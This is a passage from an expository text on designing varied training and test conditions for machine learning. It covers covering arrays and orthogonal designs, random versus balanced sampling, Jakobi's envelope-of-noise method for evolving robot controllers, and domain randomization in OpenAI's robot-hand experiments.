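For ten two-level factors, this gives a minimum of 11 settings, which rises to 12 because the number must also be a multiple of four. The same counting gives 16 for the eight factors of Taguchi's L18, and 18 is the first number from 16 up that balances all the pairs. The bound is not always attainable. At strength 4, the products of pairs of columns must also be orthogonal, which raises the bound to 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 settings, but the smallest array without repeats requires 128.

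### Covering arrays

A software tester usually wants to see whether a fault exists and has no need to estimate the size of each effect. For that purpose it is enough if every combination appears at least once, which is the definition of a covering array. Dropping the demand for balance reduces the 12 settings to six:

| Setting | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 | F8 | F9 | F10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
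| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The construction gives every factor level 0 in the first setting and level 1 in exactly three of the other five, with a different three for each factor. There are ten ways to choose three settings out of five, so it can handle up to ten factors. Any two factors take all four combinations of levels across the six settings. Both are at 0 in the first setting. Both are at 1 in at least one other setting, because two groups of three chosen from five must overlap. Each factor is also at 1 in some setting where the other is at 0, because the two groups are the same size but different.

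*Partial Covering Arrays* (2016) gives the exact limit, which Katona and, independently, Kleitman and Spencer proved. *N* settings can cover all pairs for at most C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) two-level factors, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a* and the brackets mean rounding up. Five settings can cover all pairs for up to four factors, six for ten, eight for 35, and 12 for 462.

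Every two extra settings thus multiply the number of factors that can be covered by about three and a half, so the number of settings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. For 1,000 two-level factors, 14 settings are enough to cover every pair, while a balanced design needs more than 1,000. The balanced design needs so many because each new factor takes up another orthogonal column. In a covering array, a new factor needs only a pattern of levels that differs suitably from those already in use, and the number of possible patterns doubles with every added setting.

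A probability argument extends this to more levels and higher strengths. If one draws *N* settings at random, the probability that all of them miss a particular combination of *t* levels is (1 − 1/*v*ᵗ)ᴺ. This probability shrinks exponentially as *N* grows, while the number of combinations grows only as a power of the number of factors. Multiplying the probability by the number of combinations gives the average number missed. Once that average is below 1, some list of *N* settings must miss none. For pairs of two-level factors, the average drops below 1 at 19 settings with ten factors and at 51 settings with 1,000 factors. Both counts are well above the true minimums, but the second is less than three times the first, even though there are a hundred times as many factors.

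The size of a covering array is roughly proportional to *v*ᵗ log *k*, so it grows slowly with the number of factors but exponentially with the strength. With 20 factors at ten levels each, the program that NIST distributes for building these arrays used 215 settings to cover all pairs, 3,463 for all triples and 48,374 for all combinations of four. Finding the smallest array is computationally hard, and practical tools often produce larger ones. For the ten two-level factors above, the same program used ten settings, although six are enough.

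#### What a covering array gives up

Factors 1 and 10 in the six-setting table have different levels in four settings and the same level in two. A learner trained on those settings could use one factor to guess the other with better-than-even accuracy, which would not be possible with a balanced array. If a nuisance factor is linked to something that matters to the task, such a correlation can create a shortcut that the designers meant to remove.

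A single occurrence of a combination is also less useful in training than in testing. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many software faults appear every time the triggering combination occurs, so one test finds them, while a model learns from repeated examples and may barely register a combination that appears once. The problem is worse at high strength, because a particular combination of four three-level factors fills only one setting in 81, about 1.2% of training, even if the settings are perfectly balanced. If a shortcut fails only under that combination, training may never remove it. The simulated mouse in the corner game kept heading for the corner until doing so failed in about 10% of the mazes.

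### Random settings against balanced ones

One can instead draw settings at random, as in domain randomization. This takes no mathematics but loses some coverage, and how much depends on how many settings one can use.

Take five factors with three levels each. There are ten ways to choose two of the five factors, and nine combinations of levels for each choice, so 90 pairs of levels in all. One random setting has a probability of 1/9 of containing any particular pair. Eighteen independent draws therefore all miss it with probability

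(8/9)¹⁸ ≈ 0.12

and on average about 11 of the 90 pairs never appear. A balanced design with 18 settings includes every pair exactly twice. To bring the average number of missing pairs below one by random drawing takes 39 settings. The difference bears on language-model agents, which researchers have trained under 18 settings of each kind.

The balanced design still misses many three-factor combinations. Any three factors have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of levels, and 18 settings can contain at most 18 of them, so at least nine never appear. There are ten ways to choose three factors, so at least 90 of the 270 combinations are missed. Drawing the 18 settings at random would miss about 137. Either kind of training can leave in place a strategy that fails only when three particular levels coincide. In NIST's records, between 3% and 47% of the failures required three or more factors.

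Kuhn and colleagues compared random lists with covering arrays of the same size. With ten factors at ten levels each, a covering array of 172 settings included every pair, while 172 random settings included 82% of them. It took 808 random settings to include them all. On average in their tables, random lists had to be 3.9 times as long as the covering array to include all pairs and 3.2 times as long to include all combinations of four. But much shorter random lists came close to complete coverage. With 20 or more factors, a random list no longer than the array usually included about 99% of the combinations of four.

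A very compact array can even cover fewer of the combinations it was not built for than random settings do. In one example, an array built for pairs covered 43% of the combinations of four factors and 22% of the combinations of five, while random settings covered 50% and 31%. Fitting all the pairs into few tests requires as little repetition as possible, which can leave less variety in the combinations of more factors.

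Whether 99% is good enough depends on how many faults there are. If a system has 50 faults and a random list has an independent 99% chance of exposing each one, the chance of exposing all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

#### When random settings are enough

In a simulator, a new setting may require only a few random numbers at the start of each episode. Suppose training runs for 10,000 episodes and redraws ten three-level factors each time. A given combination of levels for six of the factors appears about 14 times on average, and the probability that it never appears is about one in a million. There are 153,090 such combinations, so the average number missing is about 0.17. Random drawing therefore covers nearly all combinations up to strength 6, without anyone choosing a target strength in advance. A careful design could still even out the frequencies, but the benefit would be small.

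Designed lists are worth making when each new setting takes real work, such as mixing another clay recipe or building and debugging another set of tools. Kuhn and colleagues also suggest a mixed approach of generating random settings, measuring which combinations are missing, and adding tests for those. For a problem with 100 factors, a program could take hours or days to build a covering array, and it might fail to build one.

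### Factors that vary continuously

Friction, mass and brightness have no natural list of levels, but each range can be divided into classes, with each class treated as a level. Kuhn and colleagues describe this as standard practice in software testing and call the result "pseudoexhaustive", because it depends on the system behaving the same way throughout each class. If a robot's gripper slips at only some friction values in the "low friction" class, a test at the midpoint may not reveal it.

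Space-filling designs instead spread the settings through the whole range. The best known is the Latin hypercube. For 18 settings, it divides each factor's range into 18 equal strips and uses each strip once, matching the strips of different factors at random. This covers every strip of every factor, however many factors there are, whereas 18 independent draws of a friction value would leave about six of its strips empty.

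A Latin hypercube does not guarantee coverage of combinations, however. By chance, it could pair the lowest friction with the lowest mass, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. Each factor would cover its full range, but the two would be completely confounded and no setting would have high friction and low mass. Designers therefore add a second requirement. Some generate many Latin hypercubes and keep the one whose closest two settings are farthest apart. Others build the hypercube on an orthogonal array, so that each combination of coarse classes for any two factors appears equally often and each factor's values are evenly spread within its classes. Sobol sequences, which place each new point in a gap left by earlier ones, are convenient when designers don't know beforehand how many settings the budget will allow.

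None of these methods fills a space with many dimensions. Splitting the range of each of ten factors into a lower and an upper half gives 1,024 regions, so 18 settings leave at least 1,006 empty. The designs work well if the system depends strongly on only a few factors, which is another form of the assumption behind the interaction rule.

### Coverage of machine-learning data

Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on three kinds of classifier and three standard data sets, about incomes, mushrooms and breast cancer. They estimated how much each feature contributed to a prediction, then looked for the smallest group of features that would determine it. For most predictions, a subset of the features was enough. This is encouraging but fairly weak support, because the data were small tables and a subset can still contain more than six features. The result also concerns the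 features of a single case, whereas a shortcut may depend on conditions that stay the same across thousands of cases. *TestifAI* (2026) describes predicting how a deep-learning system behaves under many simultaneous disturbances as an open challenge for combinatorial methods.

Researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech have applied the idea of coverage to data sets, where the basic measure is the share of all possible combinations that a data set contains. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) presents measures of this kind for comparing two data sets, aiming to predict how a model trained on one would perform on the other. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) uses coverage to pick difficult test sets from a collection of handwritten digits.

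Computing this measure before training would have revealed the problem with the stars and moons, because the training pictures contained only four of the eight possible combinations of two shapes and four corners. It would have missed the problem in the pneumonia data, where coverage was 100% because both hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia. The combinations still differed enough in frequency to make the hospital a useful cue.

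Lanus, Lee and colleagues therefore measured how often each combination occurs. In a pilot study with one public data set and several classical learning algorithms, they made the frequencies uneven, which sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard methods for ranking features by importance did not predict which imbalances would matter, and adding more data did not always restore lost performance. The study does not provide a simple rule, such as a minimum count for every pair.

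*Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* (Badorf, Durso and colleagues, 2026), the newest result from this line of work, examines combinations of feature values that distinguish one class from another. It studies how the presence of these combinations in training and validation data affects a model, and also uses them to decide which features to keep. For choosing features, the method performed about as well as principal component analysis, a standard technique that compresses many features into a few weighted sums, and its results were easier to interpret. A table of distinguishing combinations could plausibly have flagged "Mount Sinai" as a sign of pneumonia, which a radiologist would have recognised as a warning. This use has not been tested, and it requires a data set that records the hospital.

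### Factors missing from the list

A coverage figure depends on how the tester divided the conditions into factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which examines models that answer questions about images, shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a tester can alter both the image and the text in four ways, each at three strengths. If "image variant" and "text variant" are two factors with 12 levels each, covering all pairs takes all 144 combinations. If the type and strength of each alteration are separate factors, 16 settings can cover all pairs. The tester can report complete pairwise coverage either way, but the 16 settings may not include a heavily blurred image with a heavily misspelled question.

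The coverage calculation leaves out any factor that nobody listed. Engineers could run all 1,024 settings of ten factors on a single version of a simulator and correctly report full coverage. If the simulator's version is then added as an eleventh factor with two levels, the same runs cover half the settings, and further work on the first ten factors would not change that. Zech and colleagues would have had no reason to list "inverted colours" before they went through the X-rays by hand. Kuhn and colleagues mention the order of events as another gap, since two runs with identical settings can differ in what happens first.

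The list of levels for a factor can also be incomplete. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its horizontal velocity, which was higher than the earlier Ariane 4's, made a numerical conversion in the software fail. By NIST's count, this was a one-factor failure, the easiest kind to find. Testing each factor's levels one at a time would have exposed it, but only if those levels had included the new rocket's velocity.

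## Jakobi's robots and the random variation of simulation details

People who write simulators have an advantage over a radiologist looking for hidden differences between hospitals. They choose every detail of the simulated world, so they have some chance of listing which details copy reality and which they made up. Nick Jakobi, a doctoral student at the University of Sussex, described a training method he built on this distinction in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997). *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the use of domain randomization in robotics to this paper.

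Jakobi worked in evolutionary robotics, where a program creates a population of small neural networks. Each network is a controller (a policy) that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor signals. The program scores every network over several trials, then produces new ones by combining and randomly altering the better ones. Doing this on a real robot is slow. Jakobi cites a team that needed 65 hours to evolve a controller that could move a robot around without collisions. Simulations run much faster, but a controller that does well in one may fail on the robot, a problem called the reality gap. The usual remedy was to make the simulation more accurate. Critics replied that for complicated robots, such simulations would take so long to build and run that they would save no time.

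### Controllers that needed the noise

Jakobi had first tried to make simulation accurate. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) modelled the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, from careful measurements of its motors and sensors. They evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. The simulated sensors and motors had either no random noise, the amount measured on the real robot, or twice that amount. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, 30 in all. They then tested the controllers on the real robot and scored each out of ten for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

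| Average mark | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Approaching the lamp | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and five runs is a small sample, but two of the failures are informative. One controller evolved without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees, which took it repeatedly around the simulated arena without a collision. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route. It then hit things because the controller did not use the sensors on one side.

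The other failure came from too much noise. A controller evolved with double noise approached the simulated lamp almost perfectly, but on the real robot it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away, earning a mark of 2. It used one light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, the light reaching the sensors was too weak to drive both wheels at once. In the simulation, the extra noise occasionally raised both readings enough to move the robot forward. The researchers had thought extra noise might help controllers cope with the simulation's errors, but this controller had come to depend on it.

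### What a simulation copies and what it makes up

Jakobi concluded that a simulation needs to be accurate only in the respects a controller relies on. The designer chooses interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task, such as how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. Jakobi calls these the base set, and the parts of the simulation that model them its base set aspects. Anything else in the simulation that a controller could come to depend on is an implementation aspect, which exists only because the program has to do something at that point.

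A single number can have both kinds of aspect. Suppose a real sensor pointing in a certain direction returns a value between 0 and 13. The simulation could return 7 every time, or spread its values over the whole interval. The interval is a base set aspect, because it is true of the real sensor. The pattern of values within it is an implementation aspect, unless it happens to match the real pattern.

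The method has three steps:

1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and model it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so much that a controller relying on any of them cannot score well consistently.
3. Vary every base set aspect slightly from trial to trial, so that controllers have to tolerate errors in the model.

The second step is meant to produce controllers that are "base set exclusive", meaning that they use nothing the designer made up. The third is meant to make them "base set robust", meaning that they still work when the model is somewhat wrong. Jakobi argues that a controller with both properties will work on the real robot. He advises basing the amount of variation in the third step on a rough estimate of how inaccurate the model is.

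An implementation aspect is a nuisance factor in the sense used for the X-rays. A base set aspect contains information the robot needs, so only the error in its model is a nuisance. Making the infrared readings completely random would also leave the robot with no way to find the walls.

### Why the variation has to come between trials

Adding a lot of noise to every implementation aspect can fail because the noise itself can become a constant feature of training. This happened with the light-seeking controller, whose sensor readings fluctuated from moment to moment in every trial.

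In an example with invented numbers, controller A depends on noise and scores 100 in a noisy trial but 20 in a quiet one, while controller B scores 90 in both.

| Average score | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial noisy | 100 | 90 |
| Half the trials noisy, half quiet | 60 | 90 |

If every trial is noisy, evolution favours A, which then fails on a robot with little noise. Varying the noise level between trials favours B instead, but only if each score is averaged over several trials, because A would still win on a single noisy trial.

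Jakobi wanted to keep noise within the trials because real sensors and motors are noisy too. He treated realistic noise as part of the base set and recommended changing its level between trials, along with everything else.

### The light in the T-maze

For his first test, Jakobi used the Khepera again. The robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a lamp on one side, then turn towards that side at the T-junction at the end. By then it could no longer detect the light, so it had to remember which side the lamp was on.

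The simulation took about 300 lines of code. The robot's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in a T-maze they give the same readings as in an endless straight corridor. Jakobi therefore modelled only straight corridors, not the whole maze. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second, facing the wall.

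In front and to the sides, this matched a real junction. Behind the robot it did not, because the simulation had a solid wall where the real maze had the opening of the first corridor. The sensor readings from that part of the wall were an implementation aspect, so Jakobi made them unreliable. In some trials they were at their maximum, in some they were low, and in others they were random. He also drew several other details anew for every trial:

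| Detail | Range |
|---|---|
| Side the light came from | left or right |
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm |
| Starting direction | up to 22.5° either side of straight ahead |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2 to 12 cm |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm |

If the first corridor had always been the same length, a controller might have timed its turn without sensing the wall. The side the light was on had to vary because it was the signal the robot was supposed to follow, like the location of the cheese in the mouse's mazes.

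For the third step, Jakobi added a random error to the wheel speeds in each trial, so that a robot steering straight ahead went in a curve. He also varied the two constants that determined how the infrared sensors responded to distance.

Each score was an average over ten trials of 15 simulated seconds. Random conditions can make a poor controller look good. A controller that always turned left would choose correctly in all ten trials about once in every 1,024 evaluations, and a run involved about 300,000 evaluations. The program therefore scored both parents again whenever they produced offspring. A typical run took about four hours, while the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months.

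Jakobi put one of the evolved networks on a real Khepera and ran 60 trials in a row, 20 in each of three mazes with corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The light was on the left in half of the trials. The robot succeeded in all 60, even though the 11 cm corridor was narrower than any in training. A controller that failed 5% of the time would have had about a 5% chance of passing all 60, so a small failure rate remains possible.

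### The triangle and the square

The second robot was a camera hanging from a gantry, a motorised frame that moved it around an arena as if it were on wheels. One of the black walls had a white triangle and a white square on it, and the robot had to go to the triangle. Jakobi's colleagues had already evolved controllers for this task on the gantry itself, which took about 36 hours. The controllers were roughly 80% reliable in suitable lighting, but failed if someone opened the blinds during the day. They failed completely under lamps flashing at different frequencies, which the laboratory called the "disco lights".

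Jakobi chose to evolve a controller in simulation that would work under the disco lights. On the camera's brightness scale of 0 to 15, the lamps could make a point on the black wall look like anything from 0 to 13, while a point on a white shape was almost always 14 or 15. These two intervals, together with the way the robot moved, were his whole base set. For the brightness within each interval, he used one of three patterns, chosen at random for each trial:

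- Values changed over time.
- Values changed as the robot turned.
- Values stayed the same throughout the trial.

Points on the floor and ceiling varied in similar ways over the full range from 0 to 15, so they were useless for finding the shapes.

Jakobi varied the base set aspects to reflect the gantry's actual faults. Its mirror was warped and badly aligned, so he shifted the simulated view by up to 8 degrees vertically and 3 degrees horizontally, and moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm. Its rollers slid and its drive belts were loose, so he varied the momentum and the wheel speeds.

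Each controller had eight trials, one for each combination of four starting positions and two arrangements of the shapes (triangle on the left or on the right). The test was a small crossed array for these two factors, and the remaining details were random.

After nearly 6,000 generations, which took about 12 hours, Jakobi tested one network on the gantry for 200 trials under the disco lights. It reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One failure happened while Jakobi was polishing the rails and his body blocked the lights, and another had no obvious cause. In the other three, which all started from the same position, the robot turned past the triangle and ran out of time.

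### How much the experiments show

Both results show that a very crude simulation can produce a controller that works on a real robot. They are weaker evidence of how much the random variation contributed, because Jakobi tested only one network on each robot and did not report evolving any without variation for comparison. The gantry controller did much better than the earlier ones, but it also had a different kind of network and different visual inputs.

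*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later compared training robot arms with and without varied simulation details. The model took camera images and a written instruction and produced arm movements. It learned five tasks, such as stacking bowls, from 100 simulated demonstrations each. Without variation, it succeeded in an average of 7.2% of trials on the real robot. Varying the background, lighting, camera position, table height and irrelevant objects on the table raised the average to 37.8%. The choice of factor mattered a great deal, since varying only the table height gave 26.6%, while varying only the irrelevant objects gave 8.4%.

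Varying a detail is not always necessary, however, because a simulation can sometimes leave it out. In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi evolved a controller for an eight-legged walking robot with 16 motors. He modelled only the movements involved in walking properly, and represented the sensors so simply that the simulation had no invented details for a controller to exploit. He varied only the order of the four situations in each test. He reports that the controllers worked on the real robot, but doesn't say how many trials he ran.

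The hypothesis is hard to refute, because whenever a controller fails on the robot, one can say that it evolved under too little variation. Jakobi acknowledges that the hypothesis is more a method than a factual claim, to be judged by whether the controllers it produces work.

### Where the method can fail

Jakobi thinks the hardest part of making the implementation aspects unreliable is identifying them. Some are deliberate, like the solid wall behind the robot, but a designer can easily overlook those that are by-products of programming, like the pattern of sensor values between 0 and 13.

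Even when a designer varies an aspect of a simulation, all the versions may share a feature. In the T-maze simulation, for example, the corridors had different widths and lengths but were always straight. A controller could have relied on this, and the tests would not have revealed it, because the real corridors were straight too. Jakobi admits that removing every common feature may be very difficult. He argues that if an aspect varies enough, controllers will evolve to ignore it much more easily than they will evolve to discover what its versions share. This is plausible for a network of ten neurons, but a more capable learner may find the common feature easily.

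Too much variation can also stop good controllers from evolving. Jakobi first tried the gantry task with the networks and genetic algorithm that his colleagues had used, but repeated runs produced no reliable controllers, and he had to switch to a different kind of network. A base set that is too small has a similar effect, because a designer who makes nearly everything unreliable may leave the robot too few reliable features to use.

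In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton tried to avoid the problem of listing aspects by adding random noise to the controller's connection weights each time the program built it. The controller had to get a simulated four-legged robot over a wall. When Stanton made the friction of the ground unpredictable, controllers evolved without the noise got worse, while those evolved with it showed no significant change. The experiments were entirely in simulation. Noise in the weights also does not change the environment, so if the target is always straight ahead, a controller can still learn just to go straight ahead.

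### Once per episode or at every step

Muratore, Ramos and colleagues report in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) that most researchers now draw the simulator's physical parameters once per episode, as Jakobi recommended, though without a rigorous theoretical reason. A practical reason is that changing the sizes of stacked cubes at every step would make them overlap or separate, which would look like movement. Some projects change some parameters once per episode and others at every step. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) describes keeping masses and friction fixed during an episode while changing the sensor noise and the delay between actions at every step.

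Jin and colleagues compared the two timings directly and got a result that seems to contradict Jakobi. The figures are average success rates on the real robot over the five tasks:

| Factor varied | Once per episode | At every step |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 20.8% | 26.7% |
| Background | 15.4% | 21.0% |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 13.7% |

The researchers suggest that constant change directs the model's attention to the relevant objects. The training method may also explain the difference. The model learned by copying recorded movements, so it could not learn to exploit the fluctuations for a higher score, as the light-seeking controller did. With 100 demonstrations per task, one background per episode gives at most 100 backgrounds, while changing them at every step gives far more. Jakobi's T-maze run had about three million trials, so it had plenty of variety.

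A designer can use different timings in different trials. In Jakobi's gantry simulation, brightness changed during some trials and stayed constant during others, so a controller could not rely on it doing either.

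## OpenAI's robot hand and how widely to vary

Jakobi's T-maze robot had a network of ten neurons. About twenty years later, researchers at OpenAI used much the same idea to train a robot hand whose network had almost 14 million adjustable numbers. They also compared narrow and wide variation on the same robot, which Jakobi had not done.

By then the method had a name, domain randomization, and some successes. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* describes how Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector that worked on real images by varying the lighting, textures and camera positions in crude computer-generated scenes. The paper itself applied the method to physics, training a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table while 95 parameters varied. For example, each part of the arm had between a quarter and four times its normal mass,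 and the puck weighed between 0.1 and 0.4 kg (the real one weighed about 0.2 kg).

The trained policy succeeded in 89% of trials on the real arm. The success rate fell to 64% when training fixed the masses of the arm's parts, 48% when it fixed the puck's friction, 29% when it fixed the time between actions, and 25% when it left out sensor noise. These percentages come from 12 to 28 trials each, so the order of the last two means little. The timing of the controller seems to have mattered at least as much as friction, though an engineer would probably think of friction first.

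### The block-turning hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) worked on a harder task, in which a five-fingered robot hand with 24 joints had to turn a block on its palm to a target orientation. Once the block was within about 23 degrees of the target, the hand got a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets, and the score was the number of targets reached.

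The policy trained entirely in simulation. These are some of the factors that varied, with percentages relative to the simulator's standard value:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% |
| Masses of the block and the hand's parts | 50% to 150% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |
| Gravity | random shift in each direction, standard deviation 0.4 m/s² |
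| Delay | each motor had a 50% chance of acting 80 milliseconds late |
| Random pushes on the block | at 0.1% to 10% of time steps |
| Camera position and angle | up to 1.5 mm and 3° |
| Image contrast | 50% to 150% |

A separate network estimated the block's position from three cameras. In its training images the robot could be any colour, but the hue of the block's faces varied by only 1%, presumably because the network needed those colours to determine which way the block was facing.

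The researchers dealt with some nuisance factors by withholding the fingertip pressure sensors' readings from the policy. These sensors respond to air temperature and atmospheric pressure as well as touch, and the simulator could not reproduce this realistically.

To find out which variation mattered, the team trained a policy without each group of factors and gave each policy ten trials on the real hand:

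| Left out of training | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 18.8 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Variation in physical parameters | 2 | 3.5 |
| Effects missing from the simulator, such as delays and random pushes | 2 | 3.5 |
| All of these | 0 | 1.1 |

The fully varied policy's scores ranged from 1 to 50, so the gap between 13 and 8.5 could easily be chance. The drop to 2 is more convincing, because without varied physics the best of the ten trials reached only 7. Sensor noise probably mattered little here because motion capture tracked the block very precisely. When the hand relied on cameras for the block's position, leaving out the noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

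Even the best of these policies did much worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was the maximum of 50. Some failures came from things the simulator left out, such as a screw hole that sometimes caught the block's edge. The team also tried a ball but managed only a few rotations in a row, perhaps because they had not varied any of the parameters for rolling.

### Ranges that widen during training

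The 2018 policy depended on the physical setup in the laboratory. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, ran the same policy again after modifying the hand, and its mean score fell from 18.8 to 4.0. Training a new policy in an updated simulator with the old randomization ranges did not help, as its mean score was 2.7. The team had tuned those ranges manually, alternating between simulator and robot, and would have had to repeat that work.

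They automated the tuning instead, with a method called automatic domain randomization:

1. Start each parameter at a single value, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. In about half of the episodes, pick one parameter at random and set it to the upper or lower edge of its current range. Draw all the others at random from their own ranges.
3. Record how many targets the policy reaches. Once there are 240 results for that edge, take their average.
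4. If the average is 20 or more (out of 50), move the edge outwards by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move it inwards by 0.02. Otherwise leave it where it is.
5. In the remaining episodes, draw every parameter at random from its current range.

The policy learns from both kinds of episode. Each step is 0.02 in internal units, which changes the cube's size by about 0.3%. By the end of training, the cube's width varied from 49 to 66 mm. Getting from 57 to 66 mm takes about 49 outward steps, or nearly 12,000 test episodes for one end of one parameter's range.

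Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall amount of variation as

*H* = (1/*d*) Σ log(upper edge − lower edge)

where the sum runs over all *d* parameters. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives the typical (geometric mean) width of a range, which makes the results on the block task easier to read:

| Policy | Typical width | Mean score in simulation | Mean score on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | at most 0.71 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
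| Automatic, same training time | 1.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longer and larger run | 1.48 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies trained for about 14 days each with the same algorithm and computing power, so the comparison is fair. They looked equally good in simulation and differed only on the real hand. The third policy also had more training, so wider ranges may not explain all of its extra success.

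The team also trained policies from scratch with fixed ranges. Wider ranges made learning slower, and all of these policies learned more slowly than a policy whose ranges started narrow and grew.

#### How often the hand solved the cube

An ordinary computer program worked out the moves, and the hand carried them out. For convenience, each trial began with a solved cube that the hand had to scramble, which is physically as difficult as solving it. The full sequence had 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube, for a total of 43 steps.

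| Policy | Mean steps completed | Reached 22 steps | Completed all 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, several months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, using only cameras to track the cube | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first three rows, sensors built into the cube reported the angles of its faces. Each row has ten trials, all with the same scramble, so 20% means two successes. The test was severe because that scramble takes 26 quarter turns to solve, and almost every other scramble takes fewer. Training the cube policies took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice.

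#### What the automatic method leaves out

Automatic widening only applies to parameters that somebody has listed. To imitate unlisted effects, the team added a small network that interfered with the hand's movements and pushed the cube, and gave it new random weights in every episode. In tests of transfer between simulators, these random networks helped more than networks trained to make the policy fail, which the team attributes to the random networks' greater variety.

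The edge tests can also miss interactions between parameters, because each test fixes one parameter and averages the score over the rest. A policy that scored 50 in 40% of the settings at an edge and 0 in the other 60% would average 20, which would still widen the range.

### Searching for informative settings

Automatic domain randomization decides how wide the ranges should be. Active domain randomization, from Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, keeps the ranges fixed and decides which settings within them to practise most. It works as follows:

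1. A group of 10 or 15 small networks proposes settings.
2. The policy runs in each proposed setting and also in a standard reference setting.
3. A classifier looks at the recorded movements and guesses which of the two kinds of setting they came from.
4. The proposing networks earn more reward when the classifier can recognise their settings as non-standard. An extra term discourages them from all proposing the same thing.
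5. The policy trains on its runs in the proposed settings.

The simplest demonstration was a spacecraft-landing game in which the main engine's strength could vary from 8 to 20. Weak engines made landing harder. A policy trained equally on the whole range did badly with weak engines, while one trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did well across the range. The active method did almost as well as training on this hand-picked range, even though nobody had specified which strengths were hard. It sampled fairly evenly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the policy could handle them, and then moved on to weak ones.

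Mehta and colleagues also tried the active method on two tasks with real robot arms. They trained five policies with each method and tested each policy on 25 targets under several conditions. The active method did at least as well as uniform sampling, and its results varied less.

However, different behaviour is an imperfect sign of difficulty. A good policy should push harder on a rough table than on a smooth one, and the classifier may detect this difference even if the policy handles both perfectly. The method could then spend training time on settings the policy has already mastered.

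### Ignoring a factor or adapting to it

The lighting in a room makes no difference to how a hand should move, so a policy can ignore it. Friction is also a nuisance factor, because the goal is the same however slippery the puck is, but the right push depends on the friction. A policy without memory has to use a compromise push that works tolerably for most pucks, while one with memory can push once and use how far the puck slides to adjust the next push.

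In the puck experiment, the policy with memory succeeded in 89% of trials on the real arm, compared with 67% for one that saw only the current moment and 70% for one that also saw the previous eight steps. In the block experiment, removing the policy's memory reduced the median score from 13 to 3.5. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that policies with and without memory learned equally fast in a simulation without variation, so memory was mainly useful for coping with variation.

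For more direct evidence, Akkaya and colleagues trained a second network to predict from the first one's memory whether the current cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was no better than chance at the start of an episode, but after about five seconds it was right more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, it was right only 50–60% of the time. They also compared four policies on the block task. The second network was right about the block's size 68% of the time with the policy trained on the least variation and 83% with the one trained on the most. Wider variation apparently made the policy more sensitive to the block's size.

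As with the medical images, being able to read information from a network does not prove that the network uses it. The researchers therefore interfered with the memory in 10,000 simulated trials. Normally, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. Erasing the memory after the tenth flip slowed the next flip, and the policy then sped up again. They measured these times only in trials that reached 50 flips, because difficult settings would otherwise have dropped out early and made the later flips look faster.

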